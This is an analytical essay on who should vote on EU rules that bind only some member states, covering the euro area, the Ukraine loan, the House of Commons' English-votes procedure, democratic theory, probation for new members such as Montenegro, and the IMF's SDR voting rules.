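The legal case for letting all members vote rests on the Treaty on European Union. Under Article 10, the Parliament directly represents citizens, while national leaders and ministers represent the states in the European Council and the Council. Article 14 describes members of the Parliament as representatives of the Union's citizens. Before the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, the treaties described them as representatives of the peoples of the states, so the governments that drafted the change deliberately moved away from national representation.

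On this view, a member elected in Stockholm should care as much about the euro as one elected in Madrid. EU citizens can also vote in European elections where they live, so some of the Stockholm member's voters are French or German.

Verhelst (2014) adds in *The Sense and Nonsense of Eurozone Level Democracy* that the treaties describe the euro as the currency of the Union, even though some states do not use it, and that the Parliament has therefore concluded that it is the euro's parliament too. But Verhelst concedes that members' nationality matters in practice, because states still have separate allocations of seats and national parties choose the candidates.

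The Parliament has repeatedly defended its position. Its 2013 resolution *Constitutional problems of a multitier governance in the European Union* stresses that no other EU institution directly represents citizens. Its 2019 resolution *Differentiated integration*, adopted by 446 votes to 138, accepts that some states may integrate further than others but insists on preserving the unity of the institutions. The Parliament is hardly neutral on this question, since a separate euro assembly would take away some of its work.

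Others share its view, however. According to the University of Exeter, people interviewed for a research project on differentiated integration thought all members of the Parliament should vote on policies that only some states have joined. Yet half of them would let only participating states vote in the European Council. They seem to accept the treaties' distinction between representing a state and representing citizens.

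The Commission and the Court of Justice also do not exclude members from states that are not bound. From 2014 to 2016 a British commissioner, Jonathan Hill, was responsible for the banking union, which Britain had not joined. This practice is easier to defend than the Parliament's rule, because commissioners and judges do not have to win elections at home.

### British members and the euro

Members have equal access to the Parliament's leading posts, whether or not their state uses the euro. Sharon Bowles, a British Liberal Democrat, chaired the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs from 2009 to 2014, during the euro's debt crisis. The committee questions the president of the European Central Bank and prepares the Parliament's position on euro laws.

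Vicky Ford, a British Conservative, was the Parliament's rapporteur for a 2011 directive on national budget procedures. The directive applied to all member states, but Britain was exempt from its articles on numerical limits for budgets. A rapporteur writes the Parliament's report, proposes changes to the law and helps negotiate the final text with the Council, so she can have much more influence than a single vote would give her.

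There were good reasons to let British members do this work. London was the EU's largest financial centre, and the same committee dealt with banking laws that applied in Britain. A rule excluding Bowles from euro matters would have made the committee switch chairs between agenda items. But nobody in Greece or Portugal could vote her out if they disliked how she handled a law that applied to them but not to Britain.

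### Would the result have changed?

In practice, the full vote matters most when members from non-participating states change a result. One way to check is to subtract their votes and count again. A proposal that passed would then fail only if those members' votes for it exceeded their votes against it by at least the overall winning margin.

Members from non-participating states did not decide the European Parliament's vote on the Ukraine loan that 24 states supported in 2026. Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia stayed out of the loan, and together they elect 57 members. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Regulation implementing enhanced cooperation on the establishment of the Ukraine Support Loan*, the Parliament approved the loan's terms on 11 February by 458 votes to 140, with 44 abstentions. Even if all 57 members had voted in favour, the terms would have passed without them by 401 votes to 140.

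The Czech government was one of the three that had declined to join the loan, but 15 of the 21 Czech members voted for it, three voted against, one abstained and two did not vote. French members, whose country was taking part, were much more divided, with 28 in favour, 27 against and 17 abstaining.

The Hungarian members voted differently in January, when the Parliament consented to the group's formation by 499 votes to 135. According to Telex's *EP approves €90 billion support loan for Ukraine, with Hungary opting out* (2026), the only Hungarian members who supported it were from the Democratic Coalition, a left-wing opposition party. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and Péter Magyar's Tisza voted against it. Tisza belongs to the European People's Party, the centre-right group that backed the loan's terms in February by 159 votes to six.

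Laws for the euro area are a harder test because the states outside the euro have more seats. The six states outside it at the end of 2026 elect 164 of the 720 members, or 23%. If these members all voted the same way, they could decide a vote with a margin of up to 164. In 2011 the ten states then outside the euro had 267 of 736 members, or 36%.

*Voting Behaviour in the European Parliament and Economic Governance Reform* (Cencig and Sabani, 2017) gives the results for four important laws from the debt crisis that applied only to euro states.

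| Law | For | Against | Abstained | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for breaking the budget rules, 2011 | 352 | 243 | 61 | 109 |
| Fines for failing to correct economic imbalances, 2011 | 395 | 64 | 201 | 331 |
| Closer supervision of euro states in financial difficulty, 2013 | 528 | 81 | 71 | 447 |
| Checks on euro states' draft budgets, 2013 | 526 | 86 | 66 | 440 |

Three of the four measures passed by a margin larger than the number of members from states they did not bind, so those members cannot have been decisive. The exception was the fines for breaking the budget rules, which passed by 109 votes.

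Cencig and Sabani report each country's vote totals across nine economic laws, including these four, but not its votes on each law. Across the nine votes, the outsiders' members voted "yes" 1,215 times and "no" 536 times, adding an average of about 75 votes to the margin. If they added that many on the budget fines, the regulation would still have passed by about 34 votes without them. They probably added fewer, since this regulation was more controversial than most of the nine. They are therefore unlikely to have decided the result, though they could have.

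Final votes do not capture all the influence members have over a law. Members may already have settled disputed clauses in closer votes on amendments, and a single member can influence the text as a rapporteur. But these figures do not suggest that members from states outside the euro area regularly impose laws on it against the wishes of the members it elects.

### Party or country?

If members voted only by party, their nationality would matter less. Cencig and Sabani tested this by estimating what made a member more likely to vote "yes" in the nine votes. Belonging to a political group that supported the law multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 65, while coming from a euro state multiplied them by only about 1.2.

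The first figure somewhat overstates the groups' power. Cencig and Sabani classified a group as supportive if at least 80% of its members had voted for the law, so they used the votes to help explain the votes. Still, the difference is very large, and earlier research also found that party mattered much more than nationality.

The smaller effect is disputed. In a study cited in Heermann's *To strengthen democratic legitimacy in a differentiated EU, turn to transnational lists*, Léa Roger and colleagues instead found that members from outside the euro area were more likely to support new fiscal rules that would not apply at home. That would be troubling, because it suggests that people approve strict rules more readily when others have to follow them.

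Cencig and Sabani counted abstentions and absences as votes against, which may explain part of the disagreement. A British member who abstained because a law did not concern Britain would therefore make the outsiders look less supportive, even though critics of the full vote would want her to abstain.

Their country figures also suggest that "outsider" is too broad a category. Counting only "yes" and "no" votes, members from euro states voted "yes" 77% of the time across the nine votes. Members from the ten states outside the euro did so 69% of the time, but the figure rises to 81% without Britain and Czechia. Differences between national parties probably explain more of this variation than euro membership does.

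Nationality may also matter more than is visible in the votes. Cencig and Sabani cite a 2010 survey in which members' home states explained 40% of the variation in their policy views, while their political groups explained 15%. A member may hold a national view and still vote with the group, which controls committee posts and speaking time. Earlier research found that when the group and the national party conflict, members tend to follow the national party, which decides whether they can stand again.

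### Four ways to represent citizens

Letting members from states that are not bound by a rule vote on it is open to an objection of principle, even if their votes never change a result. *No Representation without Integration!* (Heermann and Leuffen 2020) judges the arrangement by three criteria. Autonomy means that the people who must obey a law are the ones who authorise it. Accountability means that they can reward or punish the lawmakers at an election. Equality means that citizens and their representatives have the same status.

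They compare four models.

| Model | Who debates | Who votes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete representation, as in the present Parliament | All members | All members |
| Insider representation | A new assembly for each policy area | The same assembly |
| Partial representation without inclusive debate | Members from participating states | Members from participating states |
| Partial representation with inclusive debate | All members | Members from participating states |

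Complete representation satisfies equality but not autonomy or accountability. Suppose a member elected in Denmark votes for a rule that lets the Council fine Portugal. Neither she nor her voters would bear the fine, which violates autonomy. Portuguese voters cannot remove her at the next election, so she is not accountable to them.

Heermann and Leuffen recommend the last model. The Danish member would keep her seat and could argue against the fine in committee and on the floor, but would not vote. Portuguese citizens would then be subject only to decisions made by members from states under the same rule. This is close to the Council's rule for euro matters.

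They think this reconciles all three criteria, at least until the EU has a truly European electoral system. The claim is strongest for autonomy. Accountability would still be imperfect, because Portuguese voters cannot remove a German member who votes for the fine, but that member would have to defend the same rule to voters whose own government could be fined under it.

The recommendation also leaves some practical problems, such as how to separate debate from decision. A rapporteur from a non-participating state could shape the law without a vote, and a committee chair influences when members vote and on what. If the aim is to stop people from making rules for others, the Parliament would probably have to reserve these posts for members from participating states, at least on laws for the subset.

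Excluding members from states that aren't bound would also require changes to some voting thresholds. Rejecting the Council's position at second reading, for example, takes a majority of all the Parliament's members, which is 361 of 720. Without the 164 members from outside the euro, 361 votes would be 65% of the remaining 556. To keep the requirement at a majority, the Parliament would have to lower the threshold to 279, much as the Council recalculates its thresholds when only some states vote.

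### The objection from equality

Deirdre Curtin and Cristina Fasone defend letting all members vote. According to Heermann, they argue that taking away some members' votes because of nationality would make them second-class members and their voters second-class citizens. If members became national delegates, the Parliament could also stop symbolizing a single European people.

This objection has some force even if the excluded members would lose votes only on laws that don't concern their own countries. The Parliament's political groups cross national borders, and their members bargain over many laws at once. A Danish member without a vote on euro laws would have less to offer colleagues whose support she needed on fisheries or data protection, so she might lose influence over laws that do apply in Denmark.

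But equality can also be an argument against letting every member vote, because equal votes in the Parliament do not give citizens equal control over the laws they live under. Voters in six states that do not have to follow the euro rules help elect the members who make those rules for Spanish citizens. Spanish citizens get no vote in return on the laws that Denmark has kept out of the EU's control.

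Another defence of letting all members vote on the euro is that they already vote on other subjects that don't concern their own countries. Verhelst notes that Austrian members vote on sea fishing although Austria has no coast, and Dutch members vote on mountain regions although the Netherlands has no mountains. If no one objects to that, it may seem odd to object to Danish votes on the euro. He answers that Denmark chose to stay out of the euro, while countries don't choose their geography. A fair comparison would be a mountainous country that refused to apply the mountain rules but kept its vote on them.

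Members from states that must eventually adopt the euro have a better claim to vote. Verhelst would let them vote on lasting euro legislation, but not on the yearly economic guidance, which may have expired by the time their countries join. For legislation, this would exclude only the members from Denmark and, in 2014, Britain. Sweden is a doubtful case because it has avoided joining the euro.

Britain's departure has made it much less important to exclude members from votes on euro legislation that does not bind their states. In 2014, Britain, Denmark and Sweden together elected 106 of the Parliament's members, more than the 95 elected by the ten smallest euro states. Denmark and Sweden now elect 36, or 5% of the total. Excluding them would offend both countries and rarely change a result.

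The euro area is also only one of several subsets. Verhelst points out that different states belong to the Schengen area, the unified patent system and the enhanced cooperation on divorce law, so each subject might need its own set of voting members. He worries that the result would be a dysfunctional parliament *à la carte*. This problem seems serious if each subset has a separate assembly, but smaller if its members vote within the existing chamber. The Council already changes its voters from one item to the next, and a parliament with electronic voting could do the same. But changing the voters would also change the strength of the political groups, so groups that had a majority for one law might not have one for the next.

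Heermann proposes electing members from transnational lists to avoid the conflict. Voters throughout the EU would choose among the same candidates, who would answer to the whole EU electorate instead of one state's voters. Every member could then vote on every law without depending on a constituency outside the subset.

Electing some members from EU-wide lists would improve accountability, since Portuguese voters could punish a Danish candidate. It would not fully solve the problem of autonomy, because Danish voters would still help choose the people who make euro rules. The effect would also depend on the number of seats. In 2022 the Parliament proposed electing only 28 members this way, so almost all members would still have national constituencies. The proposal needs unanimous approval in the Council.

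### A parliament for the euro area?

Another approach is to give euro states their own assembly. During the debt crisis, these states adopted stricter budget rules and set up a rescue fund over which the European Parliament has little control. Verhelst considers three designs for an assembly that could scrutinise such arrangements.

The first option is a separate parliament elected only in euro states. It would most closely match the people who vote on the rules with the people bound by them, but citizens would have to elect one more institution, which might make the EU seem even more complicated. If governments appointed the members instead, the new parliament would have a weaker democratic mandate than the European Parliament.

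The second is an assembly of members from national parliaments. It would give a voice to the people who adopt national budgets, and governments might trust it with the rescue fund. Verhelst doubts that its members would look beyond their national interests. It would also be large, since each country would need at least two representatives to reflect different political views, and large countries would need many more. A German proposal in 2011 suggested 300 members, half from national parliaments and half from the European Parliament. *(The half from national parliaments might still be too few to reflect both population and party strength.)*

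The third design is a committee inside the European Parliament in which only members from euro states could vote. Verhelst prefers it because the members already know EU law, members from other states could still take part in debate, and the same committee could deal with the banking union. He accepts that it might split the Parliament into two camps.

The committee could not adopt laws. Verhelst explains that the present treaties require the whole Parliament to vote on legislation, so taking away any member's vote on it would require a treaty change. The committee could question the Eurogroup's president and comment on the yearly economic guidance, but the Parliament already has only a small role in that guidance. The membership of a committee that could only give opinions might not be worth a quarrel.

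The case for a euro assembly would be stronger if the euro states created a large common budget, because citizens would then have reason to demand that the people who raise and spend their money answer to them. Verhelst thinks a budget could make such an assembly indispensable. He leaves open whether the assembly is desirable without a budget, but the difficulties he lists make it look hard to justify.

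### What happened when the House of Commons tried it?

The British House of Commons has dealt with a similar problem. Since 1999 Scotland has had its own parliament, which makes laws on subjects such as health and education. Members of the Commons elected in Scotland could still vote on these subjects for England, but English members could no longer vote on them for Scotland. This is known as the West Lothian question, after the constituency of Tam Dalyell, a Labour politician who raised it in the 1970s.

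Scottish members sometimes decided the result. In January 2004 a bill to raise university tuition fees in England passed its second reading, the vote on its general principles, by 316 votes to 311. It would have failed without the votes of Labour members from Scotland, where the higher fees would not apply.

In September 2014, the day after Scotland's independence referendum, the prime minister, David Cameron, called for "English votes for English laws". Curtin and Fasone (2017), in *Differentiated representation*, state that the British debate never led to a limit on voting. By then, however, the Commons had adopted a special procedure, in October 2015, by changing its own standing orders. It did not take the other members' votes away. Instead it gave English members a veto:

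1. The Speaker, who chairs the Commons, certified the parts of a bill that applied only to England and concerned a subject on which the other parliaments in the United Kingdom could make their own laws.
2. All members voted on the bill's principles and could later amend it. If the whole bill was English, a committee of English members examined it in between.
3. A "legislative grand committee" of all English members then decided whether to consent to the certified parts.
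4. If it refused, the whole House could change them and the English members voted again. Anything they still rejected was removed from the bill.
5. All members took the final vote.

A similar procedure covered laws for England and Wales together. For some other decisions, such as whether to accept changes made by the House of Lords, the Commons took one vote and counted it twice, because the change needed a majority of all members and a majority of English members.

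The Speaker certified parts of many bills, but the English members never used their veto. The political scientists Daniel Gover and Michael Kenny evaluated the first year in *Finding the Good in EVEL* (2016). They defended the idea of an English veto but found the procedure complicated and the grand committee's debates mostly perfunctory.

The lack of vetoes doesn't prove that the procedure was useless, because the situation where it was most needed never arose. The Conservatives governed throughout this period and held a majority of the English seats, so English members had little reason to reject the government's bills. A Labour government that depended on Scottish votes, as in 2004, would have been a much better test.

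English members could use their veto to block a law they disliked, but not to pass one that the whole House had rejected. In March 2016, for example, the government wanted to let local councils in England and Wales extend Sunday shopping hours. The Commons rejected the plan by 317 votes to 286, and the votes of the Scottish National Party made the difference.

The Scottish members had a reason to vote because they feared that shops operating across Britain would respond to longer opening hours in England by cutting the extra pay that Scottish staff received on Sundays. Taking away their votes would have let the plan pass, but it would also have left them able to speak but not vote on a plan that might have reduced pay in Scotland.

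The Commons suspended the procedure in April 2020, during the pandemic, and abolished it in July 2021. The government argued that the procedure had made lawmaking more complicated and that all members should have equal status. The argument about equal status resembles Curtin and Fasone's defence of the European Parliament. Nobody had used the veto, which also made it easier for the government to give up.

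The European Parliament could copy this procedure's separate count without its extra stages. It has recorded each member's vote on final legislation since 2009, so its staff could publish a second count for members elected in participating states. This would not require a treaty change unless the count had legal force. Citizens could then see whether members from non-participating states had ever helped pass a law against a majority of those elected in the states it binds.

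## Who ought to have a vote: those bound, those who pay or those affected?

In 2016, Scottish members of the House of Commons voted on English shopping hours. The decision would not bind anyone in Scotland, but the members claimed a say because it might lower pay there. Some political theorists would give a vote to everyone whose interests a decision affects, others only to the people who must obey it. An older tradition reserves the vote for the people who pay.

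Members cannot settle this disagreement by voting on it, because somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote, as Frederick Whelan (1983) pointed out in *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem*.

### A bank rule that hurts a neighbour

Suppose eight states belong to one organisation, and each guarantees bank deposits up to €100,000. Five of them run a joint guarantee fund, which their banks finance. One of the five proposes raising the limit to €500,000 in all five.

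The higher limit would hurt a neighbour outside the group. Companies and wealthy savers there would move €20 billion, a tenth of the country's deposits, to banks in the five states, leaving the neighbour's own banks with less money to lend. The other two outsiders would lose €100 million each. Three of the five participants favour the proposal. The two largest, whose banks provide 70% of the fund's money, oppose it, and so do all three outsiders.

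| Who votes | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five states that the rule binds | 3 | 2 | Adopted |
| The five and the neighbour | 3 | 3 | Rejected |
| All eight members | 3 | 5 | Rejected |
| The five, weighted by what their banks pay | 30% | 70% | Rejected |

### Those bound by the rule

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that an association's voters should include every adult subject to its binding decisions, except temporary visitors and people with a proven mental incapacity. Theorists call this the all-subjected principle, and usually justify it by arguing that people who can be forced to obey a law should have an equal share in making it. Heermann and Leuffen's criterion of autonomy rests on the same idea.

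Dahl was writing about people. Applied to states, his principle gives the five participants a vote, and the proposal passes. The neighbour has no vote, although it may lose a tenth of its deposits. It could stop the outflow by raising its own guarantee to €500,000, but it would then have to guarantee much larger sums because of a decision it had no part in. Since no law obliges it to raise the guarantee, it is not "subject" to the rule in the usual sense.

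The principle can also include too many voters. A participant with hardly any banks would have the same vote as one with a large financial centre, because the rule formally binds both. Laws also often apply beyond the states that make them. If the neighbour's banks have branches in the five states, those branches must obey the new rule too. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide* (2016) that states apply so many of their laws to people abroad that the all-subjected principle, taken literally, would give votes to people far outside their borders.

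### Those affected by it

Goodin had earlier examined the rival principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He thinks it explains why people who share a territory usually vote together, since they constantly affect one another's interests. But he shows that the principle is very hard to limit.

Suppose only the states that a decision actually affects may vote on it. Nobody can then draw up the list of voters before knowing the result, and the result depends on who is on the list. In the bank case, if the five raise their guarantee, deposits leave the neighbour, so it should have had a vote; otherwise it is unaffected and should not have had one. But including the neighbour changes the result, because its vote turns a majority into a tie.

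Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This includes people who would be affected only by proposals that nobody has made yet, because whoever sets the agenda could have set a different one. He concludes that the principle would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything, and he takes this seriously as an argument for global democracy. Where global democracy isn't achievable, he considers limiting what a group may decide or making it compensate the outsiders it harms.

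Others reject the principle's premise that being affected by a decision is a reason to have a vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice will change the lives of all four men, but none of them has a right to vote on it. Similarly, if a bank won customers from across the border by offering better service, few people would think its competitors should have had a vote on the improvement. The neighbour has a stronger complaint, because a government guarantee draws its deposits away, but much of its loss still comes from savers making a choice they are entitled to make.

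The neighbour's own savers also gain something, since they can now keep €500,000 safely in one bank. The losers are mainly the borrowers and banks. A single national vote against the proposal would hide this conflict.

Another drawback of giving every affected state an equal vote is that the two outsiders that lose €100 million each would count for as much as the neighbour that loses €20 billion. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. That would give states with trivial losses little power, but somebody would have to measure the stakes. If the organisation counted only the deposits that move, the neighbour's loss would be almost equal to the five participants' combined gain. The neighbour would then have nearly half the votes on a rule it does not have to obey. It would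 also have a reason to exaggerate its losses.

### Those who pay for it

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, John Stuart Mill (1861) wanted only taxpayers to elect the assembly that votes on taxes. He thought people who pay no taxes have every reason to be generous with other people's money. He did not want to exclude the poor permanently, so he suggested a small direct tax on every adult, which would let nearly everyone qualify.

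The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed in his 1896 work on just taxation that parliament vote on each item of spending together with the taxes that would finance it, and that approval require a majority close to unanimity. People would then rarely have to pay for something that was worth less to them than it cost.

In the bank case, weighting votes by payments would let the two largest participants defeat the proposal. They have good reason to care, because their banks would finance most of the larger guarantee. But the same weighting would let them decide everything else the fund does, such as how quickly it closes a failing bank in one of the smaller states. The three smaller participants would have to obey rules they could never pass or block by themselves. A state whose banks were too poor to contribute would have no vote, although it might need the fund most.

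Paying can also entitle an outsider to a vote. If the fund borrowed against the organisation's common budget, all eight states could lose money, and the three outsiders could fairly ask for a say in the borrowing. This shared risk is the best argument for the votes that Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia had on the guarantee for the Ukraine loan. It does not justify a vote on how Ukraine spends the money if the participants bear all the costs.

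The neighbour might reply that it also pays, through lost lending and lower tax revenue. But if every uncompensated loss counts as a payment, the paying principle becomes the affected-interests principle and has the same difficulties. The paying principle works better when it covers only money that a state has agreed to provide or guarantee.

### Does an affected outsider need a vote?

A vote would not necessarily help the neighbour. If four of the five participants favoured the proposal, it would pass four votes to two even if the neighbour voted against it. The neighbour might do better with a right to speak early, to receive compensation or to join the group.

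If the five consulted the neighbour before settling the text, it could ask them to raise the limit by €100,000 a year, which would give its banks time to find other funding. Compensation is also possible, at least in the first years. The neighbour's banks have lost a cheap way to finance their lending, not €20 billion, since that money belongs to the savers. If replacing the deposits cost the banks one percentage point more in interest, the bill would be €200 million a year, which the participants could pay. After several years, though, it would be hard to tell which deposits had left because of the guarantee.

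Joining the fund would protect the neighbour's banks directly and give the neighbour a vote. But the countries most likely to lose deposits are those whose banks savers trust least, and the participants may not want to guarantee such banks. A right to join does little for a neighbour that cannot meet the conditions. Even a neighbour that qualifies may feel that the other members forced it to join.

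Richard Bellamy, Sandra Kröger and Marta Lorimer have tried to combine these protections in their work on differentiated integration, in which some EU policies apply only to certain member states. According to the University of Exeter, they would give the participating states democratic control of a policy, under EU law, and give the others a right to be consulted. They also recommend that no state be excluded from a policy if the policy would leave it worse off than before, and that no state be free to stay out if this makes the participants worse off. The neighbour would have a weaker claim to remain an outsider if it let its banks take risks that endangered banks in the five states.

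These rules matter more now that voters pay attention to European integration. Bellamy and Kröger, in *The Dilemma of Democratic Representation in a Differentiated European Union*, observe that until the mid-1990s governments could integrate further without much public resistance. Since then, integration has become a point of dispute between parties, and governments that favour it regularly face sceptical voters. Voters who already distrust the EU will probably distrust it more if they learn that a group of other countries has drained funds from their banks.

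The states bound by the bank rule have the best claim to vote on its contents. Those that finance or guarantee the fund should also vote on the size of their own commitments. A remedy usually suits the neighbour better than a vote, because a vote could let it stop the five from protecting their savers without being bound by the rule itself. Its case for a vote is much stronger if the five refuse to let it join and won't compensate it. It might then deserve the power to delay the rule, or a vote limited to the feature that draws its deposits away. The double majority at the European Banking Authority is easier to defend than a general veto for affected outsiders, because the authority's standards also apply in the states outside the joint supervision system.

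### What party politicians thought

Kröger, Bellamy and Lorimer's team also interviewed 35 people from political parties in Austria, Denmark, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Portugal and Romania. The University of Exeter published a summary in March 2022. It covers the interviewees' general attitude to differentiated integration, whether they thought its results could be fair, and who they thought should take part in decisions, but does not give the wording of the questions.

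A little over half gave qualified support to differentiated integration. More than three-quarters accepted that letting countries integrate at different rates could be fair, although two-thirds feared that, without checks, some states would free-ride or pay less than their share. More than two-thirds thought it wrong to exclude states arbitrarily. Half said the policies should remain open to all states, with clear criteria for joining.

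Half would give all member states a say in the European Council but only participants a vote, which is close to the all-subjected principle. They also favoured letting every member of the European Parliament vote, which fits that principle only if those members do not in effect represent their own countries.

Half of a sample of 35 is only 17 or 18 people, so the result is weak evidence of how common these views are among politicians. Interviewees from poorer and less integrated countries were generally more sceptical that such arrangements were fair. They worried about being left behind with second-class status.

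### When a member is bound but may lose its vote

Montenegro, which has about 620,000 people, is the frontrunner among the countries now negotiating to join the EU. According to the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026), it provisionally closed negotiations on taxation and regional policy on 19 November 2026. Once it joins, it will have to obey EU law and contribute to the EU's budget, and the other members' decisions will affect it, so all three principles support giving it a vote.

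In June 2026 Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg called for a discussion about temporarily limiting the voting rights of new EU members. According to Agence Europe's *Benelux, France and Germany propose limiting voting rights of new countries*, they had in mind certain areas where the EU decides unanimously, such as parts of enlargement, foreign and security policy, and the long-term budget.

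Montenegro has only about 0.14% of the EU's population, so it will seldom change the result of a qualified-majority vote in the Council. Unanimity matters most because it will give Montenegro a veto as strong as Germany's.

The same five governments also proposed making it easier to suspend the votes of new members that break the EU's basic values. At present, the EU can suspend a member's votes under Article 7 only after the other members unanimously find that it has broken those values. Liboreiro (2026), in *Five EU countries push tougher safeguards for future members*, reports that the five wanted a four-fifths majority to be enough for newcomers. If Montenegro were the 28th member and could not vote on its own case, 22 of the other 27 states could suspend its votes.

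These proposals rest on different reasons. A limit from the day of entry would apply to every new member, however well it behaved, while suspension would apply only to a government that had broken its commitments.

### Is it fair to put newcomers on probation?

The five governments were reacting mainly to Viktor Orbán's vetoes and his weakening of checks on his power in Hungary. Candidates must meet high standards before they join, but the EU loses much of its leverage over them afterwards. The governments also think stronger safeguards would reassure voters, which matters because every member state must ratify the treaty under which a country joins.

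More members would also make unanimity harder to reach. The European Commission (2026) warned that one state or a very small group of states would be more likely to block decisions in a larger Union. If Montenegro, Ukraine, Moldova, Albania, North Macedonia and Serbia all joined, 33 governments could have a veto.

Taking the veto away from six newcomers would still leave 27 others, including Hungary's. European Western Balkans (2026) reports in *EU members propose improved accession treaties to uphold support for enlargement* that the five themselves thought internal EU reform should be the main way to protect the Union's capacity to act. But that reform would require present members to give up their own vetoes, and it is easier to ask this of countries that have not joined yet.

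Some supporters would withhold the veto from new members until the EU reforms itself. The Brussels Times' *EU enlargement standoff* objects to calling this a "two-speed Europe", because the new members would accept the full obligations of membership. Denmark cannot vote on certain euro measures because they do not bind it, whereas Montenegro would have no veto over a foreign policy it had to follow. The existing members could also prolong this arrangement by failing to agree on reforms.

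Italy and six other states opposed the five governments' approach and rejected anything that could create an impression of second-class membership, according to European Western Balkans' *Seven EU countries push back against Franco-German proposal on limiting rights* (2026). They feared that new conditions would discourage candidates and weaken the EU's influence in the region. They accepted proportionate safeguards that met an objective need.

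Montenegro took a similar position. Its ambassador to the EU, Petar Marković, supported stronger safeguards if the EU agreed on the criteria before Montenegro joined and judged each breach individually. He opposed using a transitional period to restrict the country's votes in advance (Euronews, *Safeguards for new EU members need objective criteria, Montenegro's ambassador says*, 2026).

His distinction is a good one. All three principles count against taking a vote from a government that has done nothing wrong. The case for suspension is stronger, particularly if a government has interfered with elections or silenced the press, because its vote in the Council may no longer represent its citizens. Suspension would still leave those citizens subject to EU laws on which their government could not vote, so it should be hard to impose and easy to reverse.

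Milder penalties are also possible. Croatia's accession treaty had three safeguard clauses, covering the economy, the single market, and justice and home affairs. European Western Balkans' *New safeguard mechanisms* (2026) explains that the measures could include suspending specific rights directly related to Croatia's shortcomings. EPC's *Safeguards and post-accession conditionality for Montenegro* recommends similar targeted, reversible measures, such as suspending some forms of mutual recognition or making access to certain funds conditional. If a new government in Montenegro took control of the courts, for example, other countries could stop automatically recognising Montenegrin judgments. The think tank would restrict the use of unanimity only in exceptional cases and only in areas directly affected by the safeguard.

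### Fifteen years or ten?

Marta Kos, the EU's enlargement commissioner, had promised safeguards since her nomination in 2024. According to European Western Balkans' *Safeguards against backsliding* (2026), she said in February 2026 that they should not create two-tier membership for countries that followed the rules, but should "bite hard" if a country went backwards. In June the Kyiv Post reported that she had endorsed proposals that would in effect deny new members a veto for more than 15 years. Those proposals go well beyond her February remarks and the five governments' request for a discussion.

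By late October national governments were discussing whether the Commission's own proposal on safeguards was a credible basis for Montenegro's treaty, according to The New Union Post's *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions* (2026). Euronews' *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers* (2026) reports that Ireland, which held the Council presidency, then proposed a probation of ten years instead of 15, with a possible extension of five. A newcomer could therefore still spend 15 years on probation, but only if the other members extended the period.

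On 16 November, governments were still divided over whether to allow votes to be suspended and how to trigger the safeguards. Three days later, their ambassadors broadly backed a ten-year probation as a basis for Montenegro's treaty, according to Euronews' *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU* (2026). The EU could suspend a newcomer's votes for breaches like Hungary's under Orbán. This is much closer to the penalty Marković could accept than to a general limit on votes from the first day.

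Hungary's history raises doubts about either period. It joined the EU in May 2004, and Orbán returned to power in 2010. A ten-year probation would have ended in 2014 and a 15-year one in 2019, years before he vetoed the budget guarantee for Ukraine in 2026. A probation might still have helped, because he began weakening the courts and other checks on his government soon after taking office. But it would have worked only if the other governments had been willing to act in those years. A future government in Montenegro could also wait until the period ended.

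The Commission also seems to want closer supervision (Euronews, *Commission wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins the EU*, 25 November 2026). BiEPAG's *Fair Safeguards for Montenegro’s EU Accession Treaty* (27 November 2026), by Jovana Marović, accepts that member states need assurance that reforms will last, but warns against prolonged second-tier membership.

According to Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026), candidate countries will not help decide the terms of the safeguards. Montenegro must still ratify its accession treaty, so it can reject the safeguards by refusing to join. The ambassadors' support has not yet been turned into a treaty. Every existing member must also ratify that treaty, so a single government that finds the safeguards too weak or too harsh could still stop Montenegro from joining.

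## How do other international organisations confine a vote to participants?

Some organisations confined votes to participants long before the euro. Their founding texts share the principle that a state should not vote on a commitment it has not accepted, but they differ on who may create a subset, who decides which matters belong to it and who pays for the staff it uses. The oldest examples come from finance and space. Two newer bodies, one that buys supercomputers and one that oversees a treaty, deal with AI.

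### Special drawing rights at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Since a 1969 amendment, it can also create special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that its members can exchange with one another for currencies such as the dollar. If the IMF designates a participant in the SDR scheme, that state must provide usable currency in return for SDRs until it holds three times its own allocation. Any member may join the scheme, and any participant may leave by written notice.

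The IMF conducts its operations in special drawing rights (SDRs) through a separate SDR Department, which has the same governors, directors and staff as the rest of the IMF. The voting rule is in Article XXI of the IMF's founding treaty, which the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985) reproduces. On matters "pertaining exclusively" to the department, only participants can ask for a meeting of the Board of Governors, and only their presence and votes count.

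The smaller Executive Board needs a more complicated rule because many of its directors represent several countries. Suppose a director represents six countries, one of which has stayed out of the SDR Department. She casts the votes of all six on an ordinary loan, but only those of the other five on an SDR question.

Some decisions concern both departments, such as how to value the SDR, which the IMF also holds in its general account. These decisions need a majority among all members and another among participants. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944) set both majorities at 70% for the method of valuation. If participants held 80 of every 100 votes and all the outsiders objected, a proposal would need 70 of the participants' 80 votes, instead of the 56 needed in a vote of participants only. The outsiders could block it alone only if they held more than 30%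 of all votes. This gives them less power than the double majority at the European Banking Authority, where half of the outsiders can stop a standard.

All members vote on how much the participants must repay the IMF for running the department. The amount is small. For the financial year that ended in April 2014, the IMF charged participants a total of SDR 1.4 million, in proportion to their allocations.

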